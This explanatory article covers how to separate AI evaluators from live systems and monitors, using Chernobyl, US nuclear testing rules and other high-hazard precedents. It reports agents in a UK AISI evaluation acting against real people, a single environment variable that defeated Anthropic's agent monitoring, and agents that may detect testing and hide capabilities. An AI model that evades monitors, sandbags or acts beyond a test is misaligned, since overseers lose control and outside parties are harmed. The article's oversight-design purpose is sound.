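# Separating AI evaluation staff from live systems and safety monitors

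## What does it mean to separate testers from the systems they test?

AI developers, governments and independent organisations test advanced AI systems to find out what they can do and how they behave. Some tests are themselves hazardous because testers may need to turn off protections, grant the system wide permissions or connect it to the internet. Separating testers from the systems they test means limiting which controls a tester can use during such work and giving the rest to someone else. Accountants, armed forces and computer engineers developed most of the methods for doing this long before anyone tested an AI model.

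An evaluator is a person or team, inside or outside the developer, that tests an AI system and reports the results. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a new model could help someone break into computer networks. The model sits behind a classifier, a separate program that looks for signs of a cyberattack in the model's traffic and blocks what it finds. A test with the classifier running would partly measure the classifier, so the evaluator asks for it to be turned off during the test. In 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disabled the cyber classifiers of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol "to measure underlying capability", as OpenAI reported. According to UK AISI, some agents in that evaluation, most of them running another company's model, went on to act against real people and organisations.

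The classifier is a safeguard, which is anything that prevents or limits harm, such as a refusal that the developer trained into the model, a limit on permissions or a block on network traffic. A monitor is a tool that watches a system and raises an alarm, and the term includes the tool's logs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes the preparations for releasing a later model, lists both among the company's protections against cyber abuse. Trained refusals and system-level classifiers are safeguards, while offline detection works as a monitor. One component can do both jobs, as when a classifier blocks a request and also writes a log entry that an alarm reads. Bypassing a safeguard, monitor or alarm means disabling it deliberately and for a limited time. A live system is one whose failure affects real users, data or outside parties, and the term covers the developer's internal services.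 Its operator is the person or team that is responsible for running it and has authority over its controls.

Now suppose the test copy of the model and the public service read the same configuration file. The evaluator turns the classifier off and the test goes well, but the change also leaves every customer with an unprotected model for an afternoon.

Or suppose the settings are separate but the alarm takes its input from the classifier's scores. When the classifier is off, the alarm receives nothing, and the dashboard looks the same as it does when nothing is wrong. If the model starts probing machines outside the test, the alarm won't alert the staff who should know.

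Things can also go wrong without a technical fault. If the evaluator who asked for the bypass also carries it out, watches the test, keeps the log and writes the report stating that the test stayed within bounds, readers have only that evaluator's word for it. Even if the evaluator is honest, a mistake they overlook during the test will be missing from the log and the report.

### Four powers and four roles

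In each of these cases the evaluator had more power than the test required, but the word "access" doesn't specify which power. Reading a system means seeing its outputs, settings or logs. Operating it means using it as it stands, for example by sending it prompts, starting a run or giving an agent a task. Changing it means altering what it does, by editing its settings, retraining it or widening its permissions. Switching it off means stopping it altogether. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which computer security still draws on, already defined a permission as one particular form of access and contrasted permission to read with permission to write.

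Switching off needs separate treatment because it covers two acts with nearly opposite effects. Stopping the model under test usually makes things safer, so there is a case for letting many people do it. Lu (2026) says in *Safe AI Evaluation* that activity that could affect real systems or people should stop without waiting for reviewers to agree. Switching off a safeguard or monitor removes protection, which is a reason to limit that power to a few people and require some delay.

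Holding one power can also give someone another. To determine whether a user called O'Hara can get at a certain file, Saltzer and Schroeder check whether O'Hara can open it, alter the list of people who may open it, or alter the rule about who may alter that list. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a member of METR, an outside evaluation organisation, examined the tools that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read from their surroundings, caused those tools to misclassify agent traffic and made monitoring of it much less likely. Someone able to set that variable formally held only a power to change, but could come close to switching off the monitor.

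Four roles go with the powers. The evaluator and the operator have already appeared. The owner of the monitor looks after the alarm and its logs. The approver decides whether a bypass may go ahead and on what terms, which industrial plants often record in a written bypass permit. For the classifier test, one workable division looks like this:

| Role | Holds | Does without |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Operates the test copy; reads its outputs and settings | Any power to change or switch off the live system or the monitor |
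| Operator | Switches the classifier off on the test copy, and on again | The decision that a bypass may happen; any power over the logs |
| Owner of the monitor | Reads, changes and maintains the alarm and its logs | Any part in running the test |
| Approver | Grants, limits or refuses the bypass | Any direct control over the machinery |

An evaluator acts as a kind of auditor, checking the developer's claims, but also does something risky during the test and so should be checked by others. Much of the difficulty in designing these arrangements comes from having to account for both roles at once.

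### Access and independence

Separation of access limits what evaluators can technically read, operate, change or switch off. Independence of judgement means that the people whose work evaluators judge do not pay them, manage them or set their schedule. A team can have either without the other.

A developer's own test team has access about as separate as it can be if it works only inside a closed environment, has no passwords to the live system and cannot touch the monitor. But if the team's manager is also responsible for the launch date, the testers have something to lose by reporting a bad result.

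An embedded evaluator is in the reverse situation, working inside an AI developer as an outsider with access close to that of an employee. Charnock, Williams and their co-authors favour such arrangements and rely on the terms of the engagement to protect the evaluator's judgement. The evaluator would keep editorial control of the public report, and the developer could redact sensitive details but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. These terms would not prevent the evaluator from running a careless command on a live system.

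European Central Bank inspectors have both protections when they inspect a bank on site. They answer to the supervisor rather than to the bank, and Charnock and colleagues note that they receive read-only access to the relevant systems. An engineer who tests their own code with full administrator rights on the live service has neither protection.

Even an honest tester can cause an accident if they have too much access, and the remedy is mostly technical, through accounts, permissions and network blocks. A tester with too little independence can mislead everyone without touching the system's controls, which calls for remedies in contracts, funding and rules about careers. US law, for example, bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with institutions they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues cite the rule as a precedent for protecting trade secrets, but it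 also removes a reason for examiners to go easy on a future employer.

### Where the rules come from

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry out a risky action and approve or conceal it. The practice comes from bookkeeping. A clerk who receives customers' cheques should not also be able to write off customers' debts, because the clerk could pocket a payment and then erase the debt that would have exposed the theft. Accountants try to have different people authorise a transaction, hold the asset, record what happened and check the record against the asset. An evaluator who bypasses the classifier and also keeps the only log is in much the same position as a clerk with both powers, though honest error is a more likely problem than theft.

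Under the related two-person rule, two people perform the same act together instead of taking different steps of it. In US missile crews, for example, two officers must turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with noticing, in 1973, that the principle matters for computers. Once a lock needs two keys, different people or organisations can hold them, and one accident or one dishonest key-holder is no longer enough to open it. The US Air Force also requires each person to be capable of spotting an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other, a condition that paper versions of the rule tend to omit. A second signature on the evaluator's request adds little if the signer does not know what the classifier does.

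Least privilege means granting no more access than a task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Their wording covers programs as well as people, so it also applies to an AI agent that runs part of a test. They also recommend denying access by default, because a user who lacks a needed permission will soon complain and get it fixed, while a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed because the system keeps working.

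Software engineers call the environment that serves real users "production", and they keep it apart from the environments they use for testing. Each environment should have its own settings, data and passwords, so that they don't share a configuration file. Saltzer and Schroeder argued more generally that designers should minimize the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on, because each one is a possible path between those users.

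In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computers should enforce the separation of duty that firms had long practised on paper. Military computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets, but they argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error. Their most basic rule was that a person who writes or certifies a procedure for altering the accounts should not also run it on production data. Four organisations sponsored a workshop in response to their paper in October 1987, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

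In AI testing, the separate environment is usually a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which the model runs. Outer containment is the set of protections around the sandbox that stay on even when safeguards inside it are off. Lu places the monitor, the records and the controls that can block an action outside the sandbox but within the outer containment. The monitor collects its observations through a one-way channel and writes nothing to storage that the agents can reach. It will keep working when the classifier is bypassed, provided that it does not rely on the classifier for its input.

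Lu separates AI agents from the controls around them. Human evaluators write the permissions and stopping rules, review the records and decide whether testing can resume, and Lu says little about dividing those jobs among different people. A team could therefore implement the whole design and still have evaluators checking their own work.

### Why evaluators ask for more

Separation is simplest when evaluators get only the public version of the model, but this can make their tests less reliable. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the protections on a released model can hide the upper limit of what it can do, and that limits on the number of queries can leave too few results for sound statistics. The main concern is a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous capability. A developer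 might then release the model because of a reassuring score, and an attacker who later got around the classifiers would have a capability that the evaluator never saw. Testing a version that does not refuse requests, with its classifiers off, gives a better estimate of the upper limit.

The test environment also matters, because an agent may fail in a bare sandbox at something it could manage elsewhere. In the AISI evaluation, the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. Lu adds that a capable agent may detect that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour or hide what it can do, in which case an unrealistic test produces a wrong result with no sign of the error.

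Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors describe the dangers of deeper access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and inspect its classifiers learns ways to defeat them that would help an attacker if they leaked. A malicious evaluator could also use an unrestricted model to carry out an attack. They borrow remedies from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, least privilege and separation of duties.

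The classifier must be off for the test to be realistic, but the evaluator doesn't have to be the one who turns it off. An operator can disable it on the test copy once an approver has agreed. An outside evaluator with no access to the settings then has to take the developer's word that the classifier is off and that the copy behaves like the live system. Charnock, Williams and their co-authors warn that it may be difficult to verify whether a reproduced environment matches the real one. Letting the evaluator read the settings would partly address this problem, at little risk to the live service.

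## What did the Chernobyl test show about testers, operators and disabled protections?

In the classifier test, the evaluator asks for the change and an operator makes it. Electrical engineers and reactor staff divided the work similarly at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on the night of 25 to 26 April 1986. The engineers wanted a measurement from a turbine, and the reactor staff worked the controls. The Unit 4 reactor exploded less than a minute after the test began. Two workers died that night and 28 people died of acute radiation syndrome within a few weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

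The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), examined the accident twice and changed its mind. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that August. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, drew on later analysis and reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg. The commission compared the crew's actions with the plant's written procedures.

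### The test and the people behind it

A reactor needs electric pumps to keep water moving through its core, even when the station loses outside power. Diesel generators can take over, but only after a delay. The chief designer of the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type at Chernobyl, had proposed covering the gap with the turbine, which keeps spinning and generating power briefly after its steam stops. The test was meant to show whether a new voltage regulator could keep that power usable for 40 to 50 seconds. The commission thought engineers should have tested this before Unit 4 entered service in December 1983. A trial on Unit 3 in 1982 had failed, and attempts in 1984 and 1985 were inconclusive.

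According to INSAG-1, electrical specialists supplied the procedures and directed the test, on the assumption that it would not affect reactor safety. A senior reactor control engineer operated the reactor under his shift supervisors. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, ranked above them and oversaw the experiment.

Few people who knew the reactor had to agree to the test. The station's own safety group should have formally approved it, but the staff went ahead without that approval, as INSAG learned in Vienna. Soviet rules did not require the plant's managers to ask the reactor's chief designer, its scientific manager (the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow) or the regulator. Shteynberg's commission thought the test needed approval from all of them. The test changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with protections, so it was a test of the whole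 unit, regardless of what its planners called it.

### From half power to 200 megawatts

The reactor produced 3,200 megawatts of heat at full power, and the programme called for a test at 700 to 1,000. Operators began reducing power shortly after 01:00 on 25 April. At 14:00, with the reactor at about half power, the grid controller in Kiev asked for a postponement, and operators did not resume the reduction until 23:10. The night shift took over at midnight and ran the test, which had first been due during an earlier shift.

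At 00:28, with power at about 500 megawatts, the control engineer switched from one automatic regulator to another and power fell sharply to 30 megawatts. INSAG at first blamed him for missing a setting, but in 1992 it accepted that the cause was unknown. Recovering was difficult because, after a reactor's power falls, xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons that the chain reaction needs. Control rods absorb neutrons too, so the staff compensated by pulling rods out of the core. By 01:03 they had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts. They could not reach the planned level but decided to run the test anyway.

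By 01:07 they had also started two extra cooling pumps, as the programme required, bringing the total to eight. The test began at 01:23:04, when they closed the steam valves to the turbine. At 01:23:40 the control engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, which drives rods into the core. Power soared within seconds and ruptured the fuel.

Two design flaws in the RBMK explain how a shutdown could end like this. First, its cooling water absorbed some neutrons, so when water turned to steam the chain reaction could speed up and make still more steam. This feedback was especially strong at low power with most of the rods out. Second, most of the rods carried a length of graphite below the absorbing section, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod started down from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and strengthened the reaction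 there. The absorbing section came in from above, but a rod took 18 seconds to insert fully.

INSAG-1 describes pressing the button as a late response to a rise in power that began at about 01:23:30. The shift foreman ordered a shutdown, but it came too slowly. The commission instead found nothing in the instrument records before 01:23:40 that called for intervention. It could not establish why the engineer pressed the button, but concluded that pressing it started the accident. In 1992, INSAG did not claim to know what began the power surge, but thought that the falling rods probably contributed decisively.

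### Which disabled protections mattered?

The Chernobyl crew disconnected or altered several protections. In the familiar version, given by the European Nuclear Society, they "switched off safety systems so they could carry out a test". The table shows what the two INSAG reports and the Soviet commission established about each protection, and includes a fifth item that had no switch. A trip is an automatic shutdown, and the steam drums are the tanks where steam separates from water.

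| Protection | Who changed it | Did the rules allow it? | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | The test programme called for it, the chief engineer authorised it and staff closed the valves | Yes, according to INSAG in 1992; no, according to the commission | None on its start or course |
| Reactor trip on loss of both turbines | Shift staff blocked it at 00:43 | Yes; procedures required the block at low power | The trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
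| Reactor trip on low water in the steam drums | Shift staff left it on the lower of two settings | No, though the lower setting still worked | None |
| Turbine trip on low steam pressure | Shift staff lowered its setting at 00:36 | Yes | None |
| Minimum reserve of control rods in the core | Shift staff withdrew rods to hold power up | No | Probably decisive |

Staff blocked the turbine trip in the second row so that the reactor would keep running and they could repeat the measurement if the first attempt failed. INSAG-1 stated that "This trip would have saved the reactor", because it would have dropped the rods and shut the reactor down as the test began. After INSAG learned what the rods did from their highest position, it withdrew the claim and suggested that the trip might have caused the same destruction about half a minute earlier. The trips on high power and on a rapid rise in power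 stayed on throughout, but they operated about three seconds after staff pressed the button and could only drop the same rods.

The staff disconnected the emergency cooling system to avoid setting it off by accident, although Soviet experts later told INSAG that the test did not need this. When the grid controller postponed the test, they left the system disconnected, and the reactor ran at half power for nine hours without emergency cooling while the test was on hold. The commission found one procedure that let the chief engineer turn off the automatic start and another that required the system to be ready, which is why the commission and INSAG disagree about the rules. The disconnection had no effect on the outcome, but in 1992 INSAG still took the episode as a sign that plant staff and procedures treated disabling protections "rather lightly".

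The last row, on the absorbing capacity left in the core, is the one that mattered. Procedures required operators to shut the reactor down at once if this capacity fell to the equivalent of 15 rods. Just before the test it was about eight. INSAG believed in 1986 that the operator had this figure on a printout and ignored it, but the commission found that engineers at another plant, Smolensk, had calculated it from a magnetic tape after the accident. The computer that estimated the capacity was some 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation, and a low result did not trigger an automatic shutdown.

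Operators thought the reserve was for keeping power even across the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. They still bore some blame, since the reserve had already fallen to 13.2 on the morning of 25 April and the commission assumed that they knowingly carried on. But the most important protection failed through the ordinary work of holding the power steady, and a list of bypassed alarms and trips would not have included it.

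### Why the two reports disagree

In 1986 INSAG called errors and violations of procedure the major factors in the accident, and described a series of "wilful violations". It had little evidence beyond the Soviet presentation, which blamed an "extremely improbable combination" of rule-breaking by staff. INSAG could not examine the procedures, and the Soviet experts did not reveal the flaw in the control rods. It later acknowledged that it had found the Soviet account plausible and had not tried to construct others. Nuclear Engineering International adds that Western nuclear professionals also endorsed the emphasis on human error because they were anxious to reassure the public at home.

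Some of the actions first reported as violations broke no rule. INSAG-1 states that normal procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, which would make running the test at 200 a clear breach. Soviet experts had told INSAG this in conversation, but no such rule existed, though INSAG later thought there should have been one. Running at 200 megawatts departed from the test programme but broke no operating limit on power.

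People inside the Soviet programme knew from the start that the reactor's design was a problem. Measurements at the Ignalina plant in 1983 had revealed the effect of the rods, and the chief designer told other RBMK plants that he would restrict how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The restriction never came into force. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to his director, A. P. Aleksandrov, blaming the design of the core and rods instead of the staff. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings at which, according to the commission, the accident was blamed entirely on personnel errors. His institute was the reactor's scientific manager, so the official explanation took shape under someone who had a good deal to lose if the design was blamed.

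INSAG-7 moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design, the Soviet regulatory system and a poor safety culture (the attention that an organisation and its managers give to safety). INSAG still thought the operators' critical actions were "most ill judged", and its strongest criticism was of unapproved changes made to the test on the spot, when the plant was far from its intended condition.

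Parts of the newer account are also in dispute. Dyatlov, whom a Soviet court had sentenced to ten years for his part in the accident, attacked it in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, which Nuclear Engineering International published in 1995. He rejected the view that the high coolant flow had brought the water close to boiling at the core inlet and made the reactor unstable. He had an obvious personal interest, but the commission had also doubted that the extra pumps did harm and thought they might even have held back the power surge.

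### What separating the roles could have changed

The Chernobyl test showed that a test team can strongly influence operators through its programme and its goal, so the usual lesson, that testers should not touch the controls, does not fit the case well. Both INSAG reports indicate that the electrical engineers did not need to touch the reactor's controls. Their programme determined which pumps would run and required the emergency cooling to be taken out of service, and the reactor staff made those changes for them. The possibility of a second attempt then gave the staff a reason to keep the reactor running after the turbine had lost its steam. INSAG wrote in 1986 that people at the plant seemed to have decided that the test was essential, and it attributed the continued operation at 200 megawatts and the blocked trips to that decision.

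The testers' programme, though, specified at least 700 megawatts, so it would go too far to say that they steered the reactor into its fatal state. The commission thought that the accident might not have happened at that power level, although nobody had done the calculations to check. INSAG attributed the change of plan to the operating staff. Their role was to protect the reactor, but they had adopted the testers' goal and altered the test to suit the reactor's condition at half past midnight.

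A better review of the programme might have helped. INSAG believed that independent analysis of the reactor, together with formal approval for changes to procedures, would have gone a long way towards preventing the accident. The commission found nothing wrong with the programme itself and blamed the ignorance of the people who wrote it about how the reactor would behave. The plant's safety group could have signed it without knowing any better, since the people who knew about the rods were in the design organisations. Even a well-informed reviewer would have been reviewing a plan for a test at 700 megawatts, and by 01:00 that plan no longer described what the staff were about to do. INSAG argued that they should have stopped then and evaluated the change through a process prepared in advance.

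The operators could have stopped the test, because they had a shutdown button and a written instruction to use it if the rod reserve fell too low. INSAG-1 recommended giving complete authority over safety to a senior member of the operations staff, but Dyatlov was a senior member of that staff and was also overseeing the experiment. Whoever cancelled the test would have had to explain another failure to complete it, shortly before a planned overhaul. The commission described a system of bonuses and penalties that favoured production over safety, and "a long standing habit" of reaching the set goal at all costs. Someone with the authority to stop the test and no interest in its completion would have been better placed to call it off when power collapsed at 00:28.

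The commission judged, subject to further study, that from about 00:30 nobody could have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core. An independent safety officer who pressed the button at 00:45 to stop the test could therefore have caused the accident. The commission also described how a reactor could reach the same state without a test or testers. If a reactor at full power, with a permitted reserve of 26 rods, automatically cut its power to between 200 and 300 megawatts after a fault, xenon could have brought the reserve below 15 about an hour later. Shutting the reactor down at that point, as the rules required, could have repeated the events of 26 April.

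Dividing roles among the staff could not have fixed this, because the missing separation was in the machinery. One set of rods both regulated power and provided the emergency shutdown, so operators used up the protection as they controlled the reactor. Most of the changes that Soviet officials later reported to INSAG were therefore to equipment. They redesigned the rods, added fixed absorbers to the core, put a display of the rod reserve in the control room and installed 24 extra safety rods that could act within two and a half seconds. They also introduced a two-key system for bypassing the emergency protection. This addressed the casual attitude that had worried INSAG, but the bypasses on the night of the test had not destroyed the reactor.

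## Who may touch the controls during a test in high-hazard industries?

In the United States, only licensed people may work the controls of a commercial power reactor, even during a test. That rule alone would not have changed much at Chernobyl, because the electrical engineers left the controls to the reactor staff. US rules also cover other equipment that can alter a reactor's power, and require a check of an unusual test before it begins.

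### Consent from the control room

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, limits who may operate the controls as a condition of every power reactor's operating licence. Under paragraph (i) of 10 CFR 50.54, in the 2009 text of NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, the plant's owner may let only a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls, except for trainees working under a licensed operator. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines "controls" narrowly as equipment that "directly affects the reactivity or power level" of the reactor. Reactivity measures how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow or die away.

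Plenty of other equipment can change the power indirectly. Opening a steam valve on the turbine side, for example, may cool the water returning to the core, which in US power reactors usually strengthens the chain reaction. Paragraph (j) allows people without a licence to operate this equipment, but only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is present at the controls. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator to be there whenever the reactor is operating. A test engineer can therefore work a valve in the turbine hall only if a licensed operator at the reactor controls knows about it and agrees.

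The NRC has loosened both requirements for plants licensed under a newer set of rules, Part 53. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, current in July 2026, lets staff move the other equipment only while an operator is monitoring plant conditions, and does not mention consent. The NRC is less strict about who touches the controls at some of these plants, where a wrong move could do less harm because the plant should be able to get through an accident without human action. For these plants, eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to anyone whose job may involve the controls and who observes certain restrictions.

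### When a test needs the regulator's approval

A second rule, 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*), governs the test itself. It applies to tests not described in the plant's safety analysis report, which explains how the owner designed the plant and why it should withstand accidents. A test falls under the rule if it uses or controls any equipment outside its design limits, or in a way that is inconsistent with the report's analyses. Such a test would fall under the rule even if its planners called it "electrical", as those at Chernobyl did.

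The owner may run such a test without the NRC's prior approval only if it requires no change to the technical specifications, which are operating limits attached to the licence, and meets none of eight criteria:

- Four criteria concern accidents and equipment failures that the report already covers. The owner needs approval if the test would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either.
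- Two cover new dangers, meaning an accident of a different type or a malfunction with a different result from any in the report.
- One covers design limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel. The test must not exceed or alter them.
- The last covers any departure from the methods of calculation on which the safety analysis rests.

Meeting a single criterion is enough to require an amendment to the licence before the test.

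The owner's staff apply these criteria themselves. They must write down why a test needs no amendment, keep the record for five years and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. If they wrongly decide a test is harmless, the regulator may not find out until long after the test. The rule therefore depends heavily on whether the owner's reviewers understand the reactor and are free to give an inconvenient answer.

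### How a plant runs an unusual test

Even an approved test can go wrong because the crew is out of practice. US nuclear plants have special measures for "infrequently performed tests or evolutions" (an evolution is a planned operation, such as a slow shutdown). *Problems with “Infrequently Performed Tests” at Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes rehearsals in a control room simulator, classroom sessions on the procedure and a briefing just before the work starts. Lochbaum wrote about reactor safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

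Typically, a test director brings the plan and coordinates the work, a senior manager attends, and the reactor's shift supervisor decides whether the test can go ahead. Salem Study System's *Evaluation of Special Tests or Evolutions*, a set of unofficial draft notes for operator examinations at the Salem plant in New Jersey, describes one version in which the senior line manager oversees the activity and appoints a coordinator, who determines whether it needs special controls. Only the management of the operating shift can approve carrying it out. A 2020 examination question, reproduced in *Special Test or Evolution Screening*, includes the senior line manager as a wrong answer, presumably because candidates might expect the more senior person to decide.

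The shift supervisor also has to check other people's preparations for a test. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns reactors and other nuclear sites, covers this in its 1993 standard *Infrequently Performed Tests or Evolutions*. Before a test outside normal procedures, the supervisor should verify that someone has reviewed and approved it and that the crew has written guidance and training. The briefing should cover what could go wrong and how the crew would respond.

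In 2003, operators at the Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey began a slow reactor shutdown after a briefing that left out the conditions requiring an immediate one. A steam valve opened unexpectedly, cool water then poured into the reactor, and power rose from 6.5% to 13.5% in about 25 seconds. The written procedure already called for an immediate shutdown in these conditions, but the operators had not read that requirement and, according to Lochbaum, did not know about it. They waited for the surge to pass and carried on.

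In flight testing, *Test Conduct and Operations*, an outline from the Society of Experimental Test Pilots, does not allow crews to add tests in flight. They can expand selected tests only if everyone agreed to this before take-off. The outline also gives each monitoring engineer either a data role or a safety role, so that no one is relied on both to collect measurements and to notice danger.

### One test from plan to restoration

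If the coolant pumps of a pressurised water reactor stop, hot water should rise out of the core and cooler water should sink to replace it. Engineers call this natural circulation. *Natural Circulation Test*, a procedure for the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, sets out how to check that it works on the real reactor.

The plan calls for only 3% power, so the core produces little heat if the circulation is poor. One appendix covers blocking safeguards, and another lists exceptions to the technical specifications. The plant's owner could not grant itself these exceptions, because even the older version of 10 CFR 50.59 required the NRC's prior approval for a test that involved a change to those specifications (Federal Register, 1999).

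The test begins when the crew trips all the reactor coolant pumps at once. The staff watch how the reactor responds and verify that natural circulation has started, using temperature sensors at the top of the core to see how the flow is distributed. Because some safeguards are blocked, more depends on the operators, and a special instruction sets out when they should manually start safety injection, the emergency water supply. Once conditions are stable, the operators restart forced circulation, which is also part of the test. At Chernobyl, by contrast, staff left the emergency cooling disconnected for hours while the test was on hold.

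Argonne National Laboratory ran a more drastic pair of tests on 3 April 1986, about three weeks before the Chernobyl accident. Planchon, Golden and colleagues describe them in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*. The laboratory's experimental reactor lost its coolant flow in one test and its means of removing heat in the other. Both tests began at full power, and the automatic shutdown did not operate in either. The reactor shut itself down, mainly because its materials expanded as they warmed, and temperatures rose only mildly, as the engineers had predicted.

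The EBR-II team had worked up to this with earlier trials. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* covers trials in May 1985, which the team ran at reduced power to keep temperatures well below the point at which the fuel and its cladding could melt together. The team then compared the measurements with its calculations. The paper also discusses safety assessments and the changes that the tests required to the reactor's safety system. The comparison with Chernobyl shows that people can disable a protection for a test without disaster, though EBR-II's favourable physics was much of the reason.

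### Seven people who could have intervened

Operators at the Millstone plant in Connecticut took most of the recommended precautions before testing Unit 2's turbine valves on 12 February 2011. Millstone ran this test every quarter, but its crews rotated, and this one had not done it for many months (Lochbaum 2011, *Fission Stories #58*). The crew rehearsed in the simulator, and everyone with a hands-on task had a second person to check it.

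During the test, an operator tried to correct the steam pressure at the turbine and pressed the wrong button. Reactor power rose from 88% to 96% of its maximum, according to the NRC. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding* (2011) lists seven roles in the control room that should have prevented or limited the rise.

| Role | Job during the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
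| Operator on the turbine side | Stop and question any unexpected change in power | Pressed "increase" instead of "decrease", then pressed it three more times |
| Operator at the reactor controls | Stop and question any unexpected change in power | Reopened a steam valve on the shift manager's order, which added to the rise |
| Senior operator for reactivity | Monitor reactivity and check the operators, with no other duties | Withdrew control rods on the shift manager's order and raised the automatic shutdown setting four times |
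| Unit supervisor | Direct all changes in reactivity | Concentrated on the valve test and did not question the orders |
| Shift manager | Keep a broad view of the plant | Missed the rise in power and gave both orders |
| Technical advisor | Give engineering advice | Was checking steps in the valve test |
| Senior operator overseeing the test | Keep the margin of safety as large as possible | Did not recognise the mistakes or intervene |

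Millstone had licensed operators at the controls, so the licensing rule did not prevent the event. The NRC instead cited the plant for not following its procedures and for gaps in them. No procedure, for instance, prohibited raising the shutdown setting during an unexpected change in power. The senior operator who raised it thought the rise in power was a minor fluctuation and told nobody on the shift. The higher setting prevented an automatic shutdown, but the NRC concluded that the reactor had not needed one to avoid fuel damage and rated the event's safety significance as low to moderate.

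The Millstone crew members did not have independent chances of noticing the problem. Several were absorbed in the same valve test, two made the problem worse because they obeyed the same manager, and the person assigned only to watch reactivity had started helping with the work. If seven people each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a problem, all seven would miss it less than 1% of the time.

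Lochbaum also faulted the rehearsal because nobody had made a mistake in the simulator, so the checkers had never had to catch one. He suggested that instructors tell some workers to reach for the wrong switch on purpose.

### Many may stop, few may start

Rocket ranges keep safety monitoring more separate from flight operations. At Cape Canaveral, for example, the US Space Force runs the range, and its safety staff do not answer to the company launching the rocket. They agree the limits of safe flight in advance. If the rocket has a commanded termination system, a safety officer tracks its path and can send a signal to end the flight if it crosses those limits. The officer does not steer the rocket and is not responsible for delivering its satellite. Some newer rockets carry a separate onboard computer that applies the limits automatically, so the safety staff make most of their judgements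 before launch.

The launch team needs the range's agreement to launch, but the range can end a flight on its own. Reactor tests are much the same. Starting one may require a review under 10 CFR 50.59, approval from shift management and the consent of the operator at the controls, but an operator who sees something unexpected is supposed to stop the test without seeking approval. The Part 53 rules apply the same principle to plants that vary their output with demand for electricity. An automatic protection system, an automated control system or an operator must be able to immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation, and a refusal from one is enough.

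This asymmetry exists because an unnecessary stop wastes a test, some electricity or, at worst on a range, an expensive rocket, while an unnecessary continuation can hurt people who had no say. The launch company would bear the loss from stopping, but the public would bear much of the harm from continuing, which is a good reason to give the decision to someone outside the company.

The asymmetry only makes sense if stopping is safe, which was not true of the Chernobyl reactor that night. At Hope Creek, operators chose the slow shutdown because they feared that a fast one would cool the reactor vessel too quickly. Even if many people share the right to stop a test, a particular person has to make sure that it stays stopped. When operators at the Callaway plant in Missouri were reducing power in October 2003, the chain reaction died out before they had finished inserting the control rods. They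 left the remaining rods where they were for 107 minutes, according to Lochbaum, although a fall in water temperature could have restarted the reactor.

Staff sometimes have to start an action without waiting for the usual approvals. The Part 53 rules let a plant depart from its licence in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would clearly provide it. A suitably licensed operator must still approve the departure first.

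### NASA's three kinds of independence

Range safety staff can act against the wishes of the launch team because they have a different employer and a different goal. NASA tries to give similar freedom to people who have no controls at all. Its independent verification and validation programme examines software for important missions, checking both that the software meets its requirements and that the requirements suit the mission. NASA follows a common engineering standard in distinguishing three kinds of independence:

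- Technical independence means that the reviewers did not develop the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and, where possible, use their own tools.
- Managerial independence means that they belong to a separate organisation, which chooses what to examine and how. They can report a finding without first getting the developers' permission.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls their budget.

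A project can get around reviewers who have only one kind of independence. Reviewers with their own tools and expertise may never see the riskiest part of the software if the project manager chooses what they examine. If they choose for themselves but the project pays them, the project can end the review early when the findings become awkward. A separate budget and chain of command help little if the reviewers adopt the developers' assumptions, because they may then repeat the developers' mistakes.

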